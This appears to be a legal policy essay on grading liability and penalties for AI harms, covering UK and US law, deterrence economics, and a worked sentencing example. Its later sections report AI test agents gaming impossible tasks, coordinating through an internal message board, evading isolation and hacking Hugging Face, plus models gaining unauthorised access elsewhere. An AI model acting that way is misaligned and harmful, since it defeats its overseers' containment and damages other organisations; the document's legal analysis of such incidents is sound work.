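The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts responsibility along with control. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it and name a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for keeping it safe and lawful. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no driving offence if the car runs a red light.

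Control can also return to the human. When the car signals that the user-in-charge must take over, they have a set period to do so, after which they are responsible for the driving again. Throughout the journey they remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance and children's seat belts.

The company does not automatically become criminally liable in the driver's place. If the car drives badly, the authorities can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Criminal offences include withholding safety information from the authorities or giving them false safety information, with an aggravated offence if someone dies or is seriously injured. Under the Act, control therefore determines who must answer for the car, but a crime generally requires some further failure.

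This division would work well for AI penalties. The company cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody was steering when the car crashed, because it accepted responsibility before the car went on the road. However, some people may struggle to take over safely after reading or watching a film, so returning control to them could be unfair. The Act also depends on an authorisation for each type of vehicle and on a familiar standard, the careful and competent human driver. A general-purpose model does thousands of different jobs, and no such standard exists for most of them. The government expects the whole scheme to be in force in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of how it works.

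### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Control over an AI agent is not enough for a conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American hacking law that requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knowingly or intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no employee had told them to. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

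Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, who would not bring charges under the present Act. Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, disagrees with Bailey and argues that after several such incidents, companies know what their agents can do and can no longer plead ignorance.

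Kajunju's argument seems better suited to proving recklessness than knowledge. A company may know that its agents sometimes hack without knowing that one of them is inside a hospital's network today. Prosecutors could rely on wilful blindness, the rule that people cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding the truth, which Alston & Bird (2026) suggest might apply. But a company that didn't look hard enough is not wilfully blind. Prosecutors would face much the same difficulty under English law, because the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* requires the defendant to know that the access is unauthorised.

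Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close the gap in American law. It would amend the hacking law to make operators and developers of AI agents liable in both criminal and civil cases. Accounts of its fault standards differ. Before the announcement, Hawley described a bill that would punish reckless design by companies and reckless deployment by users, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives a lower standard for developers:

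| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Runs an agent that causes hacking damage or loss | Fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place |
| State of mind | Knows of the danger and disregards it | Knows, or should know, that the agent is able to hack |

Under the words "should know", a developer that never tested its agent's hacking skills could be liable if a reasonable developer would have found them, even though it may not have been reckless. This lower standard is probably the right reading, because *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes the developer's failure as not setting reasonable limits.

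On that reading, the bill matches fault to control fairly well. A small firm that rents an agent usually cannot test everything it might do, so the firm commits an offence only if it knows of the danger. The developer trained the agent and can test it, so it has to be careful. Under both rules, the fault lies in a human choice made before the hack, and prosecutors do not need to show that anybody knew about the particular computer that was hacked.

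The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that gave fatal medical advice. Bailey questions whether amending the law would help at all, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Several Republican senators at the hearing worried more about falling behind China, and the Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. It was initially unclear whether the bill had been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions*, reported that it had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported only that senators planned to introduce it. The bill has not become law.

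### Does control match a robber's role?

Role helps to decide culpability in a planned robbery, but the culpability of an AI developer, deployer or user should also depend on what each of them did. If an agent hacks a bank because of a fault in its training, the developer probably belongs in category A with the leaders of a robbery, the deployer in B and the user in C. If the deployer had switched off the safety settings to save time, the order should change. If the user had spent a week tricking the agent into the attack, the user should be in A, and a careful developer might not belong in the grid at all.

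So the parts of control would have to be assessed case by case, as courts assess roles. Even then, the comparison fails in two ways. Robbers in a gang share a plan, while an AI developer and its customer may share only a contract. Each robber has also committed a serious crime, so their roles only distinguish between people who are all guilty. The developer or the customer may have behaved perfectly well, and ranking their control does not show whether either did anything wrong.

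The leader of a robbery directs the other robbers, so a larger role normally involves more blame. A developer doesn't direct its customers in that way. It may also have great control over a model and use it well, for instance by monitoring the model closely and withdrawing it as soon as problems appear. Such care can make a developer less culpable, which isn't true of care taken in leading a robbery.

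Control would therefore work better at an earlier stage. A court could use it to decide what each company should have done, then measure how far the company fell short, as English courts do in health and safety cases. Suppose a hospital's AI system gives patients the wrong doses because the developer mislabelled some training data. The hospital notices after a week and leaves the system running for another month:

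| | Control held | What it should have done | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and updates | Check the data and warn the hospital promptly | One missed error in an otherwise careful check |
| Hospital | Use on patients, monitoring and disconnection | Stop using the system once it noticed | Ignored a known danger for a month |

The developer has more control overall, but the hospital is more culpable. A tier based on total control would reverse them.

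### Losing control on purpose

A more serious problem arises when a company has too little control. Suppose two developers sell agents that handle companies' purchasing. One keeps logs, tests its agents for hacking and can shut any of them down within a minute. The other does none of this. An agent from each developer breaks into a supplier's computers. If penalties rise with control, the careful developer faces the larger penalty, and the other is rewarded for having less control over its agents.

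California has removed a crude version of this excuse in civil cases. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system have not been able to argue in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. According to the California Assembly, supporters argued that this would prevent people from blaming the AI itself. But a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault, and both arguments may be easier to make if the system was uncontrollable.

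A fuller reply is that the developer was at fault earlier, when it chose to sell an agent it could not stop, even if it could do nothing on the day of the break-in. English criminal law treats people who lose control of themselves similarly. If a driver falls asleep and hits a cyclist, courts can convict the driver for carrying on when drowsy, even though the driver wasn't steering at the time.

The law on drunkenness goes further. In *DPP v Majewski* (1976), a man who had taken drugs and alcohol attacked people in a pub and then police officers, and said he had not known what he was doing. The House of Lords upheld his convictions for assault. For crimes that require only recklessness, a person who chose to get drunk cannot rely on being too drunk to see the risk, because the law treats the decision to get drunk as reckless and accepts that recklessness in place of awareness of the risk.

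The rule does not supply a specific intention, such as the intention to kill or cause serious injury required for murder, or the intention to steal required for robbery. Someone too drunk to form that intention may have a defence. By analogy, a developer that releases an uncontrollable agent might count as reckless, but not as intending the hack. Its decision to release the agent could not justify treating it as equally culpable with a company that had ordered the hack.

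The earlier choice must also have been blameworthy. In *R v Hardie* (1985), a man took his former partner's Valium to calm himself and then set fire to a wardrobe. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction, because people do not generally expect a sedative to make someone dangerous, and the jury should have considered whether taking it was reckless. A developer is in much the same position if its agent becomes dangerous in a way that thorough tests gave no sign of.

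The reply therefore succeeds in some cases and fails in others:

| Before release, the developer | Is the earlier choice a fault? | Probable culpability |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the agent evade its limits in tests and sold it anyway | Yes, recklessness at least | High or very high |
| Did not check whether it could monitor or stop the agent | Yes, negligence at least | Medium or high |
| Found a small risk and added reasonable safeguards, which failed | Only if the remaining risk was unreasonable | Low or none |
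| Tested thoroughly and found no sign of the danger | No | None |

The third row may be the most difficult. Recklessness in English law requires that the risk was unreasonable to take. Getting drunk has little social value, so courts lose nothing by calling it reckless, but an agent that finds new medicines may justify some risk. At the Senate hearing, most of the invited witnesses expected frontier systems to outgrow their developers' ability to control them. If that expectation alone made a release reckless, every frontier release would be reckless, and the category would not separate better companies from worse ones. A court would need to look at the particular system, what it was connected to, and which safeguards the developer had left out.

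"Release" also comes too late for some systems. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). The relevant choice in such cases was to run a capable model with a possible route to the internet. An offence that applied only to products on sale would not cover that choice.

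A grid could avoid rewarding weak control by judging each company on the control it had or should have kept. The purchasing agent's lack of logs and lack of an off switch would then each count against its developer. The AI Kill Switch Act would take this approach to the ability to shut down a model. A developer that lost that ability would be breaking the law even if no one had been hurt.

Publishers of open-weight models are the hardest case, because they give up control deliberately and cannot get it back. Their decision to release a model is therefore easy to identify, but not necessarily wrong. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks they are more likely to have the opposite effect. The security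 firm Mindgard got one open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, to produce dangerous information about biological weapons and terrorist plots.

If a terrorist used such a model, English law might not treat the publisher as having caused the deaths. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the victim had made a free and informed choice to inject. A terrorist's choice to attack is also free and informed, so a prosecutor would probably do better to charge the publisher with an unsafe release, if Parliament created that offence. The court could then consider which tests the publisher ran before release, while it still controlled the model, which abilities it found, and whether it could have withheld the most dangerous ones.

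## Should compensation be graded as well as punishment?

A fine for an unsafe release would go to the state, and people hurt in a resulting attack would still need money for their care and lost wages. Damages normally match the victim's loss, so fault decides only whether the defendant pays, not how much. A court could conceivably set damages using the same grid of harm and culpability as the fine.

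Suppose two firms' delivery drones each hit a cyclist, and each cyclist needs £2 million for care and lost earnings. The first firm had missed a software update. The second had switched off the collision sensors to save battery power. In English law, each firm would normally owe its victim £2 million. Health and safety fines in the highest harm category rise with culpability from £300,000 to £4 million. If damages rose as steeply, the second cyclist would receive about 13 times as much as the first for the same injuries.

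In a few cases, blame does affect how much a defendant must pay. Someone who commits fraud must pay for all the losses it directly causes, while a careless defendant pays only for foreseeable kinds of loss. English courts can also award exemplary damages to punish the defendant, but only in narrow cases, such as when the defendant expected to profit from the wrong even after compensating the victim. American courts award punitive damages more widely, usually for malice or recklessness.

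### What victims can claim in English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in its July 2026 statement that existing English law can generally deal with AI harms without a special regime. Courts do not have to follow the statement, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to be highly influential.

Existing law leaves some victims without compensation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that, in the absence of fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The main exception is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products. The Act generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, so it might help the family of a child injured by a household robot but not the family of someone who died after following a chatbot's advice. The Law Commission plans to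 review this limit, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who advised on the statement.

Some organisations also owe a duty they cannot pass on. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that uses an outside company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even though it took every reasonable step, and it would then have to recover the money from the developer.

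Most other claims depend on negligence. The developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to owe one, because it can't foresee every use. Firms that build applications on such models, the "squeezed middle" in A&O Shearman's phrase, may therefore have to compensate victims without being able to recover the cost from the model's developer.

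The Taskforce is much more willing to blame developers and deployers when a system acts autonomously. It thinks one or both are "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an AI agent hacking into a computer.

English law already considers blame when deciding who pays. If a business ignores the warnings that came with an AI system, a court can reduce the damages it receives for contributory negligence. If two defendants are liable for the same harm, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets the court divide the damages between them based on how blameworthy each was and how much each contributed to the harm.

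Suppose a hospital noticed that its AI system was giving patients the wrong doses but left it running for a month. If a patient lost £1 million, a court might make the hospital bear £800,000 and the developer, which had mislabelled some data, £200,000. The patient could still claim the full £1 million from either, so culpability would affect what each defendant paid without changing what the patient received.

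### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, would remove the need to prove fault when a frontier model causes a catastrophe.

| Question | The bill's answer |
|---|---|
| Who is liable? | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and control a frontier model |
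| Who is exempt? | Independent deployers, application builders, resellers, cloud providers, suppliers of tools and data, users and universities |
| What counts as catastrophic? | At least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
| Over what period? | A single event or any 12 months for deaths and injuries; any 12 months for property damage |
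| What about open-weight models? | The developer is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release |

The bill adds up deaths over a year, so it would cover the chatbot that killed 2,000 people in separate homes, a case Anthropic's draft might miss. But the threshold is still abrupt, because families would have to prove negligence if 99 people died but not if 100 did.

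The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier development to blasting and handling toxic chemicals, which remain dangerous even with safeguards. Courts often impose strict liability on such activities. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil gives another reason for strict liability. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the journey was worthwhile or a smaller car would have done. In AI cases, they would likewise ask whether a developer followed established safety practices, but probably not whether it should have built the model at all. A developer that has to pay for all the harm its model causes has to consider that question itself.

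All the frontier developers that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable, which means that a victim could claim the full amount from any of them. A developer that paid could then recover part of the money from the others, according to:

- how far each one's contribution to the model's capabilities caused the harm
- how far each one contributed to the way the model was set up when the harm occurred
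- how close each one's actions were to the harm, in time and in function

The list does not include blame, so if one frontier developer built a model carefully and another recklessly stripped out its safeguards, the court would divide the cost only by how much each contributed to the harm. The reckless developer might still pay more, because removing the safeguards made a large difference. An English court could also increase that developer's share because it was reckless.

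The exemption for deployers is harder to defend. If a hospital ignored clear warnings about a frontier model and hundreds of patients died, the developer would be strictly liable. Victims could still sue the hospital for negligence, but the bill gives the developer no right to recover money from the hospital and cancels any contract in which the hospital agreed to cover the developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute wants to stop developers pushing liability onto smaller firms that can't test the models. A rule that protected only careful deployers would do this without excusing reckless ones.

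The bill lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties on top of damages, up to $5 million per violation, with no maximum if the violation involves catastrophic disruption of critical infrastructure. This seems a poor way to rank harm, because the penalty per violation would be capped for a disaster that killed 10,000 people without damaging any infrastructure, but not for a long power cut.

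### The case against broad liability

a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* makes the opposing case. The venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups and acknowledges its financial interest in the rules. It argues that developers held liable for their users' misconduct would make their products much less useful, for instance by refusing broad categories of requests. Some developers might not release a product at all, even if it would make people safer.

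a16z also fears a "liability cartel", in which only the largest companies could afford the lawsuits. A company with $100 billion can survive a $1 billion judgment that would destroy a start-up. a16z would normally presume that users are responsible for what they prompt a model to produce, and would consider caps on damages. It also wants each defendant to pay only its own share of the damages (several liability).

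Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still have strong reasons to invest after paying for the harm they cause. That is a good answer when developers earn most of the benefit their products create, but it is less convincing for something like a free model that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases. Such a model may save many lives and earn its developer almost nothing, while the developer would pay for every disaster it caused.

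The model bill avoids much of the problem with start-ups by exempting firms that only use or adapt somebody else's model. A new company training its own frontier model would still be at a disadvantage against a rich rival, as would one that published its model's weights. However, a company too small to pay for the damage from a catastrophe could ignore much of the risk.

### Setting the sum by the chance of escape

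Economists studying deterrence ask what sum would make a company take proper care. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) revived this approach, which dates from the eighteenth century. Polinsky and Shavell's *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998) gives the basic formula for the sum as the harm divided by the probability that the wrongdoer has to pay.

Suppose an AI company causes £100 million of harm and the authorities catch such companies one time in four. If the company pays £100 million when caught, its average cost is £25 million, so it has no financial reason to spend £50 million on preventing the harm. If it pays £400 million when caught, its average cost is £100 million, which equals the harm and makes the £50 million worth spending.

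This calculation doesn't include blame. A company that made an honest mistake and one that deliberately cut corners would both owe £400 million if they had the same chance of escaping liability. Under proportionality, the second should pay much more. The sum rises with harm under both approaches, so they conflict mainly over culpability.

The formula can produce larger awards against more blameworthy companies when those companies are harder to catch. If a company causes £100 million of harm and destroys the evidence, it might have only a one in ten chance of having to pay, so the formula gives £1 billion. If another company causes the same harm but reports its own mistake and is certain to pay, the formula gives £100 million. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) also mentions that courts may need larger awards to remove the illicit gains from malicious acts.

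Craswell (1999) points out in *Deterrence and Damages* that in most legal systems the worst offenders are more likely to be punished than those who commit marginal offences. A company that ignored a dozen written warnings is easier to convict than one that narrowly misjudged a test. In such cases, the formula would multiply the harm by a smaller number for the worse company, which is the reverse of proportionality.

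Craswell also argues that the multiplication is almost never necessary. In his example, a firm has a 1 per cent chance of a toxic leak that would cause $6 million of damage, and it can reduce the damage to $5 million. The improvement is worth $10,000 to society on average. If the firm has a 25 per cent chance of having to pay for a leak, it saves only $2,500, which is too little incentive. But if the improvement also cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the firm's average payment falls from $15,000 to $5,000, and it saves the full $10,000 without any multiplier.

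A fault standard gives courts more freedom to consider blame. Suppose the company in the first example pays only when it was careless, and proper precautions would have cost £70 million. Any sum above £280 million then makes it cheaper to take the precautions, so a court could charge £300 million for negligence and £600 million for recklessness and deter both. But if courts sometimes mistake careful companies for careless ones, very high sums can make companies spend too much on precautions. Such mistakes seem likely while the standards for AI development are unsettled.

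When deterrence and blame support different sums, a court cannot always choose a figure between them. *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages* (Diamond, 1997) finds that considering both can justify damages higher or lower than either would alone.

The £400 million could be split, with £100 million going to the victims as damages and £300 million to the state as a fine. The company would have the same incentive to take care, and the victims' compensation would not depend on how often other companies escaped liability.

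### When the company cannot pay

Even carefully calculated compensation has little effect on a company that cannot pay it. Suppose a developer worth £5 billion releases a model with a one in 100 chance of causing £20 billion of harm. The average harm is £200 million, but the owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their average loss is £50 million. They would have no financial reason to spend £100 million on a safeguard that removed the risk.

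Weil argues in the magazine Noema that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could be. Partly for this reason, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think lawsuits should support regulation rather than replace it (*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). Adding more defendants helps only a little. In a discussion under Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil estimates that joint liability would raise the largest harm companies could pay for by less than ten times.

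Weil's solution is to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, when a smaller accident reveals a similar danger. For example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug might be unable to recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill. If they sue and the court finds that releasing the system also created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would have to pay a millionth of the estimated cost of human extinction as punitive damages, divided among the patients.

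Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for each patient's award:

*Punitive damages = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)*

- **N** is the average harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or released the system.
- **C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>** is the patient's share of all the harm that the company can be expected to compensate.
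- **E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>** measures how closely the patient's injury is connected to the possible catastrophe, compared with the average injury. If precautions that halved the chance of the injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2.

The punitive damages can be enormous. At the transport planners' £2 million a life, a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people gives an N of £16 billion. A patient who suffered £1 million of the £10 million total harm would receive £1.6 billion in punitive damages, assuming an average connection to the catastrophe. The developer worth £5 billion could not pay all the patients, so the problem of bankruptcy would return. As with near misses, the sum would also depend on which expert's estimate of the risk the court accepted.

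These damages have little to do with punishment, despite their name. Under the proposal, a developer could owe them without malice, recklessness or even negligence, so they are more like a charge for creating a risk. This may be a sensible way to deter companies, but a court following the English sentencing method could not justify a punishment of billions of pounds for a developer who took reasonable care. Paying the charge to the state would at least avoid awarding £1.6 billion to one patient.

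Weil accepts that the proposal would need legislation in practice and that it would not work well if company leaders expected few small accidents before a catastrophe. A company could also train its model to avoid embarrassing small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. The last part of the formula is meant to limit this by giving larger awards for injuries that are closely connected to the catastrophe.

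Compulsory insurance would help even if no small accident came first. Weil would require developers to have insurance before training a model and before releasing it, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. An insurer that might have to pay £10 billion has good reason to examine a model carefully and can refuse to cover one that looks too dangerous. But it has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond that amount. Insurance can also make developers less careful unless safer ones pay lower premiums.

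The Future of Life Institute's model bill does not require insurance. If a developer with $5 billion in assets and no insurance caused $50 billion of harm, its victims might receive ten cents for each dollar they lost, however strict the developer's liability was.

### Which parts of liability could have tiers?

The amount of compensation should generally stay the same whatever the defendant's culpability, but other parts of liability could have tiers.

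The *fault standard* could be stricter for more dangerous systems. Ordinary negligence could apply to most AI systems, and strict liability to catastrophes caused by frontier models. A middle tier could follow a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design. Under the bill, a developer would be liable for an agent's conduct if the same conduct by a human would be a civil wrong, provided that neither the user nor any firm that modified the agent intended it or could have foreseen it. This could cover an agent that secretly steals people's identities after a user tells it to start a profitable business. The tiers should depend on what the system can do, which a developer can assess before release, rather than on how much the developer is to blame afterwards.

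Punitive damages could rise with blame or with the chance of escaping liability, but a single scale cannot do both accurately. It would be simpler to let a criminal court grade the punishment by harm and culpability, and to charge companies separately for the risk of harm that nobody could compensate. Courts and regulators would have to check the total so that a company did not pay twice for the same risk.

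Caps on compensation could also depend on culpability. A cap makes insurance easier to buy and protects a careful company from ruin, but it leaves victims to bear any loss above the limit. Under British shipping law, shipowners can normally limit their liability for an accident, but they lose that protection if they caused the loss intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. An AI developer could similarly lose its cap if it knew a model was likely to kill people and released it anyway.

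*Shares between defendants* fit the English sentencing method best, because courts can base each defendant's share on its culpability without reducing the victim's compensation. This works only if each defendant is liable to the victim for the whole loss (joint and several liability). If the hospital in the example above went bankrupt, the patient could then claim the full £1 million from the developer. If each defendant were liable only for its own share (several liability), the patient would receive only the developer's £200,000.

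## How would the English method grade a real AI incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The incident is a useful test of the English method because no employee ordered the break-in and OpenAI has published a long account of what went wrong.

This calculation is an illustration, not a prediction. Nobody has charged OpenAI with an English offence. The calculation uses the health and safety guideline for organisations and assumes that Parliament had extended the offence that guideline covers to companies that lose control of AI systems.

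### What happened

OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) agree on the outline. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. But some, mostly those whose tasks turned out to be impossible, looked for ways to cheat. They used an internal software service as a message board and reached the internet through it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

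Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they also accessed five customer datasets but affected no other datasets, models or applications that customers use (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

Hugging Face shut down the intrusion on its own, KQED reports, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

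There had been earlier signs, according to OpenAI:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network, which set off an alert | On-call staff investigated and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Had taken administrator control of the internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about |
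| 7 July | | Restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet by a new route | Detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response, so most of the public evidence about warnings comes from the company. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online. The difference hardly matters, because the court would judge the company's conduct.

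### What is in dispute

On 4 August, State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, and asked it to preserve its records. Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama opened an investigation later that month, and that OpenAI promised to slow model development while it overhauled its research systems. California sued on 16 November.

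The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes allegations that no court has yet tested:

| Question | OpenAI's position | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Could OpenAI have foreseen the attack? | It came from a rare and unexpected combination of events | It was "entirely foreseeable" |
| Did OpenAI respond properly to earlier signs? | With hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response | It ignored or missed them for weeks |
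| How did OpenAI find out? | It investigated an alert of its own and then contacted Hugging Face | OpenAI says it learned only when Hugging Face told it |
| Has OpenAI been open about such incidents? | It has published detailed reports and worked constructively with the state | It has withheld details from investigators |

According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

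California relies on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a separate violation. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and an order making OpenAI change its practices, which might cost the company more than the penalties.

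### Choosing a harm category

The English method is hard to apply from its first step, because the guideline's harm table covers death, disability and illness but has no entry for stolen data, damaged property or loss of control over an AI system. Its lowest level, C, includes "all other cases". That phrase presumably means less serious injuries, since the guideline is about risks to health and safety, though read literally it could cover stolen data.

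We assume here that stealing another organisation's private data and credentials is as serious as level B harm, which normally covers permanent conditions and lasting disability. This is debatable, because most people would consider losing the use of a hand worse than losing a dataset, but a break-in at a platform that many other companies rely on could do widespread damage.

The next question is how likely harm was when OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI could point out that it had just blocked the known routes. California could answer that agents had got out before, and that METR counted tens of thousands of agents in the new tests, any of which might find another way out. The test also made an escape more likely. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

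If the court chooses a medium likelihood of Level B harm, the case starts in harm category 3. The court must then consider moving it up because, on the assumed scale, the breach seems to have endangered many people and caused actual harm. Many customers kept data on the platform, and the agents took some of it. These factors put the case in category 2.

The court could reach the same result by taking a more serious view of the risk. If it thought the agents might have done something as bad as killing people, it would choose level A, which with a medium likelihood gives category 2 directly. It should not then move up to category 1, because the actual harm was less serious than the harm risked.

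### How much was OpenAI to blame?

The facts point to several levels of culpability:

| Culpability | Facts that point to it | Starting point, harm category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards, and restarted the tests two days after finding a serious compromise | £2m |
| High | It let the test continue after the June alert, and agents had been evading its controls since May | £1.1m |
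| Medium | It had isolation, monitoring and a response team, but they did not work well enough together | £600,000 |
| Low | The agents used software flaws that nobody had known about, and OpenAI had fixed the earlier ones | £100,000 |

These are the starting points for a large company, and the step from low to medium makes the most difference.

Low culpability seems hard to defend on OpenAI's own account. The guideline's examples of low culpability include having no warning of the risk, but OpenAI had several warnings. This was also not a minor failing in an isolated incident. The agents escaped in July through new software flaws, but OpenAI already knew that they were looking for such flaws.

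Very high culpability requires a deliberate breach or flagrant disregard for the law. OpenAI removed safeguards deliberately, but it had a sensible reason, since a test with them on would not show what a model could do without them. It also relied on the isolated environment to contain the danger. Prosecutors would need stronger evidence, such as a message in which a senior manager accepted that the agents would probably get out again.

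The main dispute would be whether OpenAI's culpability was medium or high. OpenAI could compare itself to Nestlé, which had inadequate safety assessments and was rated medium. OpenAI took the compromised service offline, removed shared credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker before restarting. Its point about other labs would also carry some weight, because failing to adopt recognised industry standards is one example of high culpability. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) mentions METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. There may therefore have been no settled standard for OpenAI to break.

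The guideline's other examples of high culpability, such as failing to make appropriate changes after earlier incidents, do not depend on an industry standard. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July how significant the communication between agents was, even though responders had identified the message board on 27 June. This division of knowledge could defeat a fraud prosecution, but under the health and safety guideline it looks more like a systemic failure.

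OpenAI's repairs are also evidence against it. The company says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had already used similar monitoring, but mainly for its internal coding agents. A prosecutor would argue that a practical precaution was available and OpenAI had not applied it where the danger was greatest. High culpability therefore seems the better choice, though a court that heard all the evidence might disagree.

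### Adjusting the fine for OpenAI's size

For a large company, which has a turnover of at least £50 million, high culpability and harm category 2 give a starting point of £1.1 million and a range of £550,000 to £2.9 million. But OpenAI, with an assumed turnover of £10 billion, is far above that threshold. Another figure in the billions would not change the starting point.

Judges have dealt with very large organisations in different ways. The British Safety Council describes some who kept the figures for large companies, others who doubled the starting point or went to the top of the range or beyond, and others who moved up one or even two harm categories. On these facts, the methods would give:

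| Method | Figure | Share of £10bn turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting point | £1.1m | 0.011% |
| Double it | £2.2m | 0.022% |
| Move up to harm category 1 | £2.4m | 0.024% |
| Go to the top of the range | £2.9m | 0.029% |
| Charge the same share of turnover as a £50m company | £220m | 2.2% |

The last method is only for comparison, since the guideline rules out relying on a formula. But the usual practice of doubling the starting point may no longer be enough, because it would leave OpenAI's fine inside the range for large companies, and courts should now consider going outside that range. If OpenAI were fined the same share of turnover that Nestlé finally paid, 0.04 per cent, the fine would be £4 million.

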